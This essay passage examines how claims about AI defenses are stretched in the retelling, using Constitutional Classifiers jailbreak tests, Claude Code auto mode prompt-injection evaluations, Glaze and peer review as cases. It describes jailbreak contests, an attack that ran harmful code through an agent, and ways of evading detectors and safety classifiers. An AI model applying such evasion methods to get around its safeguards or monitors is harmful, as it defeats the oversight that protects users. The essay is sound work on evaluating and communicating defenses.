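The study was observational, so it does not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist who overstates a result to the press officer may also overstate it to a reporter. Still, the study gives a good reason to check the press release before blaming the journalist. Sumner and colleagues measured exaggeration against the published paper, so they would not have counted overstatements in the paper itself.

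The study covered health research at universities. AI companies often publish a defense paper and its announcement together, and may sell the product that the defense protects. They have a commercial reason to exaggerate, but their announcements can also be more accurate because the researchers are easy to consult. The study can't show which effect is stronger for these companies.

People increasingly learn about research from chatbots. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Even when prompted to be accurate, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B made the conclusions too broad in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those written by people.

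Newer models have since replaced these, and the texts came from science and medicine, so the percentages do not apply to today's summaries of defense papers, though the same kinds of error probably occur there. A model that changes "resisted" to "resists", or shortens "an early prototype" to "the system", removes a condition from a security claim without changing any number.

### Constitutional Classifiers: what the paper claimed

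In early 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, published a defense with a claim that can be traced through most of these steps. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They trained the filters on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

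The main claim concerns universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as prompting approaches that reliably get past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and produce highly detailed harmful information. In the main test, the domain was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks because they think a non-expert would need reliable help with most steps of a complex process to do serious harm.

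Of the 405 people invited to attack a prototype, 183 took an active part. Each tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. A language model scored each answer against one from a model without safeguards. The testers knew how the system was built and found out which answers had passed, so in these respects the test was harder on the defense than many real attacks would be.

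None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model, although nine answered more than six. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers exploited the grading and were less useful than they looked.

One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on an implementation error that let some text through after a filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues therefore did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable if the claim covers only the classifiers, but if it covers the whole system that the testers were attacking, the system failed. Two footnotes explain this exclusion, but the abstract omits it.

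The abstract otherwise describes this test carefully. It limits the claim to "an early classifier-guarded LLM" and to jailbreaks that extract information "at a similar level of detail to an unguarded model across most target queries". It also puts the effort at over 3,000 hours, near the bottom of the estimated range of 3,242 to 7,417. But it leaves out that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Refusing that much traffic makes it much easier to block jailbreaks.

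Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it differently.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active human testers | Automatically generated prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attempts succeeded |
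| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |

The abstract by Sharma and colleagues ends by concluding that "defending against universal jailbreaks while maintaining practical deployment viability is tractable", but neither version of their defense had been shown to do both. People had attacked the prototype for thousands of hours, but it was impractical to deploy, and the practical version had faced only automated attacks. The best evidence connecting the two results is a further test in which the improved method, with rules for a wider range of weapons, did better than the prototype on a sample of the human testers' prompts while refusing about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. The testers had written those prompts to attack the prototype, though, so Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not be fully representative.

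### The company's summary

Anthropic's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 3, 2025), counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model gave a detailed answer to "all of the queries", whereas the definition in Sharma and colleagues' paper requires "the vast majority". A method that got fully detailed answers to nine of the ten questions could be universal under the paper's definition but not under Anthropic's, so the stricter test makes "no universal jailbreak" easier to claim. The change began in the paper, which also used the all-ten test for some of its results.

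At the top of the post, the company wrote that the updated version had achieved similar robustness "on synthetic evaluations". A few paragraphs later, it left out that condition and wrote that the improved system had achieved "a similar level of robustness". A reporter could quote either sentence.

The summary's most quotable result was that the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic said the 10,000 prompts were synthetic, but not that the attacks in this test targeted ten questions about chemical weapons. The paper describes a set of 5,681 prompts that were kept separate from the training methods. The researchers had also removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, which helps explain the high starting rate. On the sample of human testers' prompts, the success rate was about 14% without classifiers and 0.5% with the prototype's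 classifiers. Both comparisons show a large improvement, but neither starting rate measures how often ordinary jailbreak attempts succeed.

The company did keep several important caveats. It acknowledged that the prototype refused too many harmless questions, though it left out the 44% figure, and warned that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak. It also recommended using other defenses alongside them.

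### The headlines

VentureBeat's headline included the words "blocks 95% of jailbreaks" and attributed them to the company. The number came from the automated test, but the headline omitted the word "synthetic", so the number seems to cover any jailbreak people might try. The article opened with a warning that developers may never be able to stop every jailbreak.

TechRadar overstated the scope of the result in its headline, "Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks". The article also understated the improvement by reporting an 81.6% reduction in successful jailbreaks. The success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, which is a drop of 81.6 percentage points but a relative reduction of about 95%.

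MSPoweruser's headline *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* suggests that the classifiers already protected the Claude models people were using, but Anthropic was still testing the method before putting it into its products.

A newsletter item, *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, merged the two versions of the system. It reported that the system had withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to jailbreak it and had reduced successful attacks to 4.4% with minimal increases in refusals. The first claim also leaves out the word "universal". People did get the prototype to reveal some harmful information, and Anthropic paid them $95,000.

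Other outlets were more careful. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025) suggested that this "could be the strongest shield against jailbreaks yet", which compares it with other defenses without promising that it will hold. Slashdot's headline, *Anthropic Makes 'Jailbreak' Advance To Stop AI Models Producing Harmful Results*, described the purpose of the work and gave no success rate. Communications of the ACM repeated Sharma's comment that the team was not calling the system bulletproof and that the real question was how much effort a successful jailbreak would take.

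Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the test conditions and criticized them because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. He was objecting to the choice of target, so his criticism would apply even if every journalist had reported the claim accurately.

Sharma and colleagues answer that complex processes have many steps. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the attacker will get detailed answers for all ten only about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use the same 60% in their own simplified model, which they call illustrative. The argument works best for an attacker who knows nothing about the subject. An expert who lacks only one step would get it 60% of the time, so Willison's objection is much stronger for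 that attacker.

### The public challenge

The company invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from February 3 to 10, 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. It later reported that 339 people answered at least one question, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

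The Decoder (2025) quoted a February 9 post by Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, who reported that someone had passed all eight levels but that "a universal jailbreak has yet to be found". Four days later, the company announced that one participant had found one. A second jailbreak was borderline, and the other two winners got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anyone who repeated Leike's statement after the announcement was wrong, even if they quoted it exactly.

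The result shows that the classifiers do not make universal jailbreaks impossible, but the company had never claimed they did. It is consistent with the paper's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the earlier test.

"One universal jailbreak" also leaves out that four participants got detailed answers to every question, whether by one method or several. Sharma and colleagues had combined each tester's reports in part of their analysis because attackers can combine jailbreaks in practice. Measured that way, the demo had four successes. The company said that its automatic grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would have, and that it had deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. Both conditions made success easier, so four successes in a week does not predict how often attackers would succeed against a product.

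### How the claim changed afterwards

When Anthropic introduced a second generation of classifiers in 2026, it repeated that the first generation had "reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%" but no longer mentioned that the prompts were synthetic. It also wrote that the first generation had increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, without saying that this increase was not statistically significant in the original sample of 5,000 conversations. The second omission makes the old system look slightly worse, so dropping a condition doesn't always favor the defender.

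The company acknowledged that one universal jailbreak had been found in "a bug bounty program", but did not say which program. Participants had found none in the two-month program described in the paper and one in the public demo.

For the new system, it reported 1,700 hours of testing, 198,000 attempts, one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak so far. It expressed the vulnerability as a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries, or one in 198,000. A reader could mistake this rate for an attacker's chance of success, but someone who has found a vulnerability can use it repeatedly.

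By June 2026, Anthropic was making a similar claim about cybersecurity. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for that model, and defined one as a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". The definition specifies neither the number of questions nor the level of detail required, so readers cannot tell whether the bar is higher or lower than in 2025. The company also wrote that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that someone would likely find a universal jailbreak eventually.

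The government had just ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model, apparently because of a narrower jailbreak. The company called this a misunderstanding. Officials may have read "no universal jailbreak" as "no jailbreak", but their letter gave no details, so they may just as easily have understood the claim and decided that a narrow jailbreak was serious enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the government lifted the order on June 30 after the company trained a new classifier.

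The meaning of "jailbreak" was also in dispute. When a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5's answers on sensitive subjects, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. The company's 2025 summary had defined jailbreaks more simply, as inputs designed to get past a model's guardrails and make it produce harmful responses.

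For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Earlier that year, Anthropic had drafted a severity scale on which "critical" is the highest of five levels and universality is one of four factors. If the new sentence uses that scale, it is a different claim from the old one. A universal jailbreak would rank at the bottom of the scale if it gave attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, and a narrow one could rank at the top if it revealed a sufficiently dangerous flaw. The statement about Fable 5.1 could therefore be true even if Anthropic had found a universal jailbreak below the critical level, so readers can't use the two sentences to judge which model is harder to jailbreak.

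## How deployers and users read test results as assurances

Someone who has read a defense result with all its conditions still has to decide whether to rely on the system. The result covers only past attacks on one version, so they have to judge how well the version they will run would withstand future attacks.

### From "no tested attack succeeded" to "safe to deploy"

Suppose testers attack a system n times and never succeed. A deployer who concludes that the system is safe to use needs four premises:

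1. **Same system.** The deployer will run what the testers attacked, with the same model, settings and surrounding software.
2. **Same attackers.** Real attackers will do the kinds of things the testers did.
3. **Same stakes.** A failure would cost the deployer no more than the people who judged the result acceptable had assumed.
4. **Enough tests.** The testers made enough attempts to rule out a failure rate that the deployer could not accept.

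The number of tests is partly a matter of arithmetic. The other premises depend on facts about the deployment, which the testers usually don't know.

A deployer can also draw the weaker conclusion that the system is safer than what they use now. That conclusion requires a fair comparison but not a perfect score. A filter that misses 10% of attacks is a good replacement for a person who misses 80%, even if neither makes the system safe.

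### A replacement for the user's approval

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, in which a Claude model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the user for permission before most of these actions. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Separate software, which Anthropic calls probes, checks for hidden instructions in the web pages and files that Claude reads.

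Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), offered the new mode as a safer alternative to switching off permission checks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) announced that new sessions on three of Anthropic's plans would start in auto mode, which had matched or beaten manual review on every measure the company tested.

The evidence against manual review is strong. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of permission prompts, and 97% by August. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test this, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six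 that auto mode would have let through.

The participants worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers guarding their own data might be more careful. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect different people or tasks.

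Both results support the conclusion that auto mode is safer than an average user who clicks through prompts, but they don't show that it is safe, since it missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

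Zero successes do not mean that the true success rate is zero. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With n = 720, the limit is about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario may not be independent. If Claude recognizes a trick the first time, it will probably recognize it the next nine times too. If all ten attempts always have the same outcome, the test contains only 72 independent pieces of evidence and the limit rises to about 4%.

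An attack success rate of 0.4% can still matter, because one malicious web page can reach many agents. If 1,000 agents read the page, the attack would work about four times.

Another Anthropic test shows how much the success rate depends on whether it is counted by attempt or by scenario. The July 2026 system card for Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each. With probes switched on, about 14 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.18%). These all fell within four scenarios, so the attacker eventually succeeded in 10% of the scenarios. With only ten attempts per scenario, the testers would have had about an even chance of seeing no successes at all, so ten failed attempts can't show that a scenario has no weakness.

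Neither limit covers new kinds of attack. Both calculations treat the 72 scenarios as a random sample of what the system will face, but an attacker can look for attacks that aren't in the sample.

The zero also gives little information about how much auto mode contributes. Without it or any other added safeguard, the company's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% on the same scenarios. If that average covers the same three models, it is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Assuming attempts are independent, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no successes in another 2,160 attempts even if auto mode had no effect.

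Results from an older model are better evidence that auto mode helps. Anthropic reports that in a July test of 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode. Anthropic ran that test internally and on a different product, Claude Cowork. But many attacks got past Opus 4.8 on its own, so the test could measure how many auto mode stopped. In the Trajectory Labs test, almost no attacks got past the newer models, so there was little for auto mode to stop.

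### Did users get the tested system?

Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code version 2.1.205 with three models. According to *Choose a permission mode* in Anthropic's product documentation, sessions start in auto mode by default only from version 2.1.228, and users can also run the mode with older models such as Opus 4.6. Anyone who got auto mode through the new default was therefore running a later version than the one Trajectory Labs tested.

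Trajectory Labs also built its own browser connection so that it could test Claude Code and OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, in the same way. It did not test the protections in either company's browser extension. Anthropic therefore advised readers to treat the result as a measurement of the underlying model, not of all the safeguards in a deployed product. These differences could make the real product safer or less safe than the tested one.

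The model can change during a session. When certain safety classifiers flag a request, an older model may answer it. In Anthropic's system card from September 2026, auto mode stopped every attack on three of four models in 110 browser scenarios. The only successful attack was in a Fable 5 session that had already switched to Opus 4.8.

In an October update to its August post, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps and noted that the post's data were only for Claude Code. Users of other Claude apps would need separate evidence that the August results apply to those apps.

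Test results also depend on the tasks used. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of auto mode, used 128 prompts that made the user's intention clear but left the permitted scope or risk unclear. The classifier missed a much larger share of harmful actions than the 17% Anthropic reported for real traffic, particularly because some file edits bypassed it. The two rates describe different tasks, so one does not refute the other. A company whose staff often give vague instructions might learn more from the independent test.

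### Attackers who keep practicing

The Trajectory Labs test used attacks optimized against an older model, Opus 4.7. This made the comparison between the newer Claude models fairer, since none of them had been the original target, but it also made the test a weaker measure of how auto mode would withstand someone who studied it and revised their attacks. DeepSec had a similar weakness when it replayed attacks made for an undefended model.

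In both system cards, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security", citing Nasr and colleagues' work on adaptive attacks. The September document also shows how quickly a good result can change. The table gives results for Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, with extended thinking and probes but without auto mode's classifier.

| Attacker and date | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
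|---|---|---|
| First attacker, July | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| First attacker, September | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, September | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The September tests included replies from the older fallback model, which may explain some of the increase for the first attacker. The much larger jump came from an automated attacker that had trained longer on a wider range of attacks. These tests left out the classifier, so they don't measure how often the stronger attacker would succeed against auto mode.

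Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive" because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used to score it. The company argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and that they risk detection if they keep trying. That is a good reason not to treat 18% as an everyday attack rate. But Claude Code is a public product, so attackers can practice on their own copy before attacking someone else's. Making auto mode the default also gives them a standard configuration to practice against.

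A result from one setting also may not hold in another. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, an attacker succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the figure had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer who had seen only the coding result could have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model operate a desktop.

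### What the company wrote and what its staff said

Anthropic ended its August post by warning that auto mode relies on classification and "does not eliminate risk", and that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, changes to the classifier reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic told readers not to take 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were synthetic.

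In the blog entry *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) recalls asking at a conference in July how Anthropic's own staff ran Claude Code safely. Cat Wu, an Anthropic employee, replied that they had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison next quotes her narrower claim that for prompt injection and data theft, the risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

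After the August post appeared, her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote on Twitter that they should have called it "defeating the lethal trifecta". "Lethal trifecta" is Willison's term for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

These claims came from an answer on stage and a possibly playful tweet, so it would be unfair to read them as strictly as a technical paper. But they reached developers who had to decide how to run coding agents. The comparison with an average reviewer had much better support than the claim about every attack, at least for dangerous commands. However, the study of 1,053 testers did not test prompt injection.

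Willison readily accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve one action after another. But he pointed out that it missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence before believing that Anthropic had solved prompt injection.

The product documentation could support either a cautious or a confident reading. In it, Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. On the same page, a table of common setups lists the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", but adds that a container or a sandbox (which limits the files and networks a program can reach) would provide further protection. A developer in a hurry could easily take "None" as the answer and miss the warning.

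News readers could also interpret the July browser result too broadly. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, suggests a general conclusion, even with "may". The article explains that the zero attack success rate came from 129 scenarios, held only with auto mode on, and applied to products such as Claude Cowork. Without those protections, 3.7% of attacks succeeded.

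### A later attack and the charge of contradiction

In late August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting harmful code to run through Claude Code while Opus 5 was working in auto mode. Willison (2026) recounts in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked Claude's command. A count of successful attacks would not show that auto mode had also blocked Claude's attempts to stop the program.

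The reported success rate of 60% to 80% came from three sets of five runs, as Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Two sets had three successes and one had four. Three successes in five runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. Rehberger himself noted that the samples were small and did not give a general success rate. The runs are enough to show that the attack could work, and the exact rate matters less for an attacker who can try again.

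Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that the attack worked "up to 80% of the time" and that Anthropic considered the behavior to be working as designed. A user who relied on auto mode to prevent the attack would need to know that the design did not cover it.

Willison first discussed the finding as a prompt injection. Three days later he corrected this, after a commenter pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. He instead called it a "confused environment attack", meaning that something in the agent's surroundings led the agent to cause harm.

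Whether the attack counts as prompt injection matters to someone designing a defense, because software that looks for hidden instructions can't detect an attack that contains none. If it was not prompt injection, it is also not evidence against a low prompt-injection rate. Either way, it is a counterexample to the claim that Anthropic had mitigated every attack, and the harm to the computer's owner would be the same.

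Trajectory Labs reported that none of its 720 attempts succeeded. Security Arsenal's *Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) said its finding "directly contradicts" that result. The firm, which sells security testing, also claimed that the official evaluation had ruled out such an attack. But a success with a different attack is compatible with 720 failed attempts, and the in-scope rule for breaks applies here too. The new attack does contradict the wider belief that auto mode makes Claude Code safe to run anywhere, which some readers may have inferred from Trajectory Labs' result.

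Security Arsenal was right that a vendor's evaluation is a snapshot and not a guarantee. But its first recommendation was to take developers out of auto mode and have people approve commands again. In Anthropic's study, people approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so human approval could be an even weaker safeguard than the classifier. The firm also recommended isolated environments, as did Rehberger. These can limit the damage even when the person and the classifier both make the wrong decision.

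### Practitioners who rely on their suppliers

Interviews from before coding agents became common suggest that many organizations were poorly prepared to check the assumptions behind a test result before relying on it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organizations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Some that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

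It is often reasonable for customers to rely on a supplier's tests, since the supplier can test its own model better than most of them can. But the supplier cannot know everything a customer will connect to the model or how much harm a failure would cause there. Nobody tests the complete system if the supplier and the customer each expect the other to do it.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer et al., 2022) reports that developers often confused attacks on machine learning with other security threats. They also thought about security in terms of entire workflows, whereas most academic research concentrates on individual models. This wider view helps protect a product, but it makes a result about one model easy to misread. A developer who thinks of "the system" as everything from the database to the user interface may assume that a robustness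 figure covers all of it.

Neither team showed practitioners a robustness result and asked what they would conclude from it. The interviews therefore give reasons to expect misreadings but don't show how common they are.

### Artists who rely on Glaze

Individual artists have fewer ways than a company to check a defense. Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes faint changes to a picture before an artist puts it online. These are meant to mislead an image generator that someone later trains on the picture to imitate the artist's style. Shan and colleagues (2023) reported that Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against the countermeasures they tried.

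The Glaze team warned users on its website that the tool was "not a permanent solution" to imitation by AI, because a future method might overcome it and expose previously protected art. The main practical difficulty is that an artist can't recall every copy of a picture that other people have already downloaded, whereas a company can update a defective filter for everyone. The relevant attackers for an artist therefore include people who will use methods nobody has invented yet.

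Press headlines differed in how much of this uncertainty they kept. In 2023 The New York Times called Glaze a tool that "could protect" artists, while TechCrunch used the headline "Glaze protects art from prying AIs". TechCrunch's headline is a generic statement of the kind DeJesus and colleagues studied in psychology. It includes no success rate and no indication that the protection might expire.

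In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues re-tested Glaze and two similar tools. They asked people to compare imitations made from protected and unprotected art, and concluded that imitators could get around all three protections with little effort. This result corrects an overly broad headline and also counts against Shan and colleagues' claim that the protection worked against people who tried to overcome it.

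Hönig and colleagues wrote that tools such as Glaze gave artists "a false sense of security". Their experiment measured the quality of the imitations, not what artists believed, so they were assuming that artists trusted the tools. That is plausible for an artist who posted work only because of Glaze. An artist who would have posted the same pictures anyway lost less, and even a weak obstacle might have discouraged some casual imitators.

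### What people expect from "differential privacy"

More direct evidence about readers comes from research on differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting individuals in published statistics. In *"I need a better description"*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people to learn whether they cared about the leaks that the method prevents, and what they expected after reading descriptions like those that companies and journalists use.

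People were more willing to share private information when they learned that certain leaks were less likely. But descriptions of the systems shaped their expectations haphazardly, and those expectations could be wrong, depending on the system.

A user who learns only that differential privacy protects their information cannot tell what hackers would find if they broke into the company's database. Some systems add random noise to the data on the user's own device, so the hackers would find noisy data. Others send the original data to the company, which adds noise only to the statistics it publishes, so the hackers would find the original records. Both kinds of system can correctly use the term "differential privacy".

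Users can make this mistake even when the result isn't exaggerated and the proof is sound, because the description leaves out who might obtain the data and when, and users fill the gap with their own idea of privacy. Cullen and colleagues feared that the word "guarantee" would have a similar effect. The surveys support the part of their argument about expectations, but they did not test whether anyone gave up another safeguard. Because the surveys were about data sharing, they also can't show how often people would misread a certificate for an image classifier or a zero in a prompt-injection test.

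## What peer review rewards and misses

A reader who can't test a defense may judge it by where it was published. Tramèr and colleagues also relied on venue when they chose thirteen defenses to re-test in 2020, taking acceptance at a leading conference to mean that independent reviewers had found the work interesting and sound. All thirteen defenses were much weaker than reported, so acceptance was a poor guide to whether the figures were accurate.

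### Carlini's account of the incentives

Carlini, one of the team, discussed the causes in his February 2020 essay on whether defenses were improving. His biggest concern about the way conferences choose papers was scope, and his argument has four steps:

1. Reviewers tend to reject a defense unless it has amazing results and claims to work under every threat model.
2. Conferences therefore turn away good papers that claim protection only against a restricted attacker.
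3. Authors who want to publish claim protection everywhere.
4. Almost every paper that claims strong results under all threat models is wrong, so the claims that get through are mostly false.

Authors may restrict a threat model by assuming, for example, that the attacker can't see the model's weights, but they may not choose which attack the attacker then uses or limit the options to a short list.

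The first step can't be literally true of the thirteen defenses, because each assumed a limit on how far an attacker could change an input, so none claimed to stop every attacker. The step fits better if "every threat model" means attackers who know everything about the model, since all thirteen claimed white-box robustness. But Tramèr and colleagues studied only accepted papers, so their work can't show how reviewers treated papers with narrower claims.

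Carlini also gave three broader causes. Testing a defense is hard, especially for machine-learning researchers who aren't used to thinking like an attacker. Qualified reviewers are scarce. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had also each recently received between 50 and 100 defense papers, so a few were likely to get no reviewer who could judge the tests. If each of 50 papers has a 95% chance of getting at least one expert reviewer, the chance that all 50 get one is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

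The last cause is that authors gain nothing by breaking their own work. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then defeats it has a negative result that conferences won't publish. Authors have limited time, and nobody requires them to spend it on attacks that could make their paper unpublishable. Carlini doesn't accuse them of running bad tests on purpose.

By 2024, Carlini thought that hundreds or even thousands of people could break such defenses. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had just accepted, for the second year in a row, a paper with mathematically impossible figures, and he concluded that its reviewers had been either unable to do the job or too overworked to do it well. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defense at a leading security conference before he did. If so many people have the skill, the shortage is partly because they have too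 little reason to use it on other people's papers.

### Protecting the model on its own

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) seem to make the opposite complaint in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They write that the research community will consider a defense unworthy of further study unless it can "perfectly secure an isolated model in the worst case scenario" and also withstand future attacks. The model is isolated because the test leaves out the rest of the system, such as query limits and staff who investigate suspicious activity. Attackers can therefore query the model as often as they like, unnoticed.

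This standard gives researchers little reason to study protection outside the model. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for testing AI security, lists 31 defenses against adversarial examples. According to Eykholt and colleagues, all of them either filter the model's inputs or try to make the model more accurate under attack.

Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers are much more lenient with attacks than with defenses. In one paper at the 2023 USENIX Security conference, a hospital employee evades software that looks for improper access to patient records. The employee has white-box access to that software. In another version of the attack, the employee knows only part of the access log, but that part still contains about 24,700 entries a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know about 140. A real attacker would probably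 need help from the hospital's IT staff, who could bypass the software altogether. Eykholt and colleagues find similar assumptions in many other papers, including one of Eykholt's own.

They also tested Blacklight, a detector outside the model that looks for runs of nearly identical queries, which attackers tend to produce as they adjust an image. Without a detector, two standard attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded in all 100 trials. With Blacklight, one succeeded 7 times and the other 13 times before the detector raised an alarm. Testing the classifier alone would not have shown this protection.

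The detector's first result came from attackers who made no attempt to avoid detection. Eykholt and colleagues report that attackers succeeded almost every time once they hid their queries among enough harmless ones. The detector may still be worth having, because the extra queries take time and cost money, and the attacker has to guess how many queries the detector remembers. But a reader who saw only the first result would have badly overestimated the detector, and reviewers ask for adaptive attacks to prevent that mistake.

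### High scores that reviewers can't check

Carlini objects that peer review lets in bad defenses, while Eykholt and colleagues object that it keeps out useful ones. Both can happen at once if reviewers demand impressive numbers but can't check how the authors got them.

Thermometer encoding, for example, turned out to make an adversarially trained model less accurate under a stronger attack than the one its paper used. The paper was accepted with results from the weaker attack, and it would probably have been rejected if it had included the stronger attack and reported the result.

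Reviewers who respond to broken defenses by asking for higher accuracy under attack can make the problem worse, because this favors papers that report results against the weakest attacks. Asking for more thorough testing has the opposite effect.

### What the public reviews show

NeurIPS published the reviews of papers it accepted in those years, including some of the thirteen defenses. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a defense meant only for attackers who change a limited number of pixels. No NeurIPS reviewer objected to that restriction, and one praised the practical motivation. Another warned that an attacker who knew the defense might still get past it, and said they "would not be surprised" if such an attack appeared. The authors' response didn't remove this doubt, but the reviewer still called the work a nice contribution.

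A NeurIPS reviewer of *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) liked the paper but wanted more evidence before being convinced of the method's merits. The conference's short summary of *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) praised its "very promising results" but did not mention the attacker or how hard anyone had tried to break the defense.

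At least one reviewer anticipated the weakness and supported the paper anyway, so a lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation. That support is reasonable if a conference accepts papers for their ideas, but it means outsiders are wrong to treat acceptance as confirmation of the robustness figure.

Eykholt and colleagues looked at two defenses that ICLR rejected in 2020. A reviewer of one thought it was merely a clever version of gradient masking but did not name an attack that would defeat it. A reviewer of the other told its authors to run adaptive attacks. The authors had already run some, and they got no answer when they asked what a stronger one would look like.

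Those authors had reason to be frustrated. But Tramèr and colleagues' re-tests, published the same year, found masking even in papers that had argued at length against it, so a reviewer had good grounds to suspect it without a specific attack in mind. The first of the two papers, *Compressive Recovery Defense* (2020), appeared at another conference that July after being rejected.

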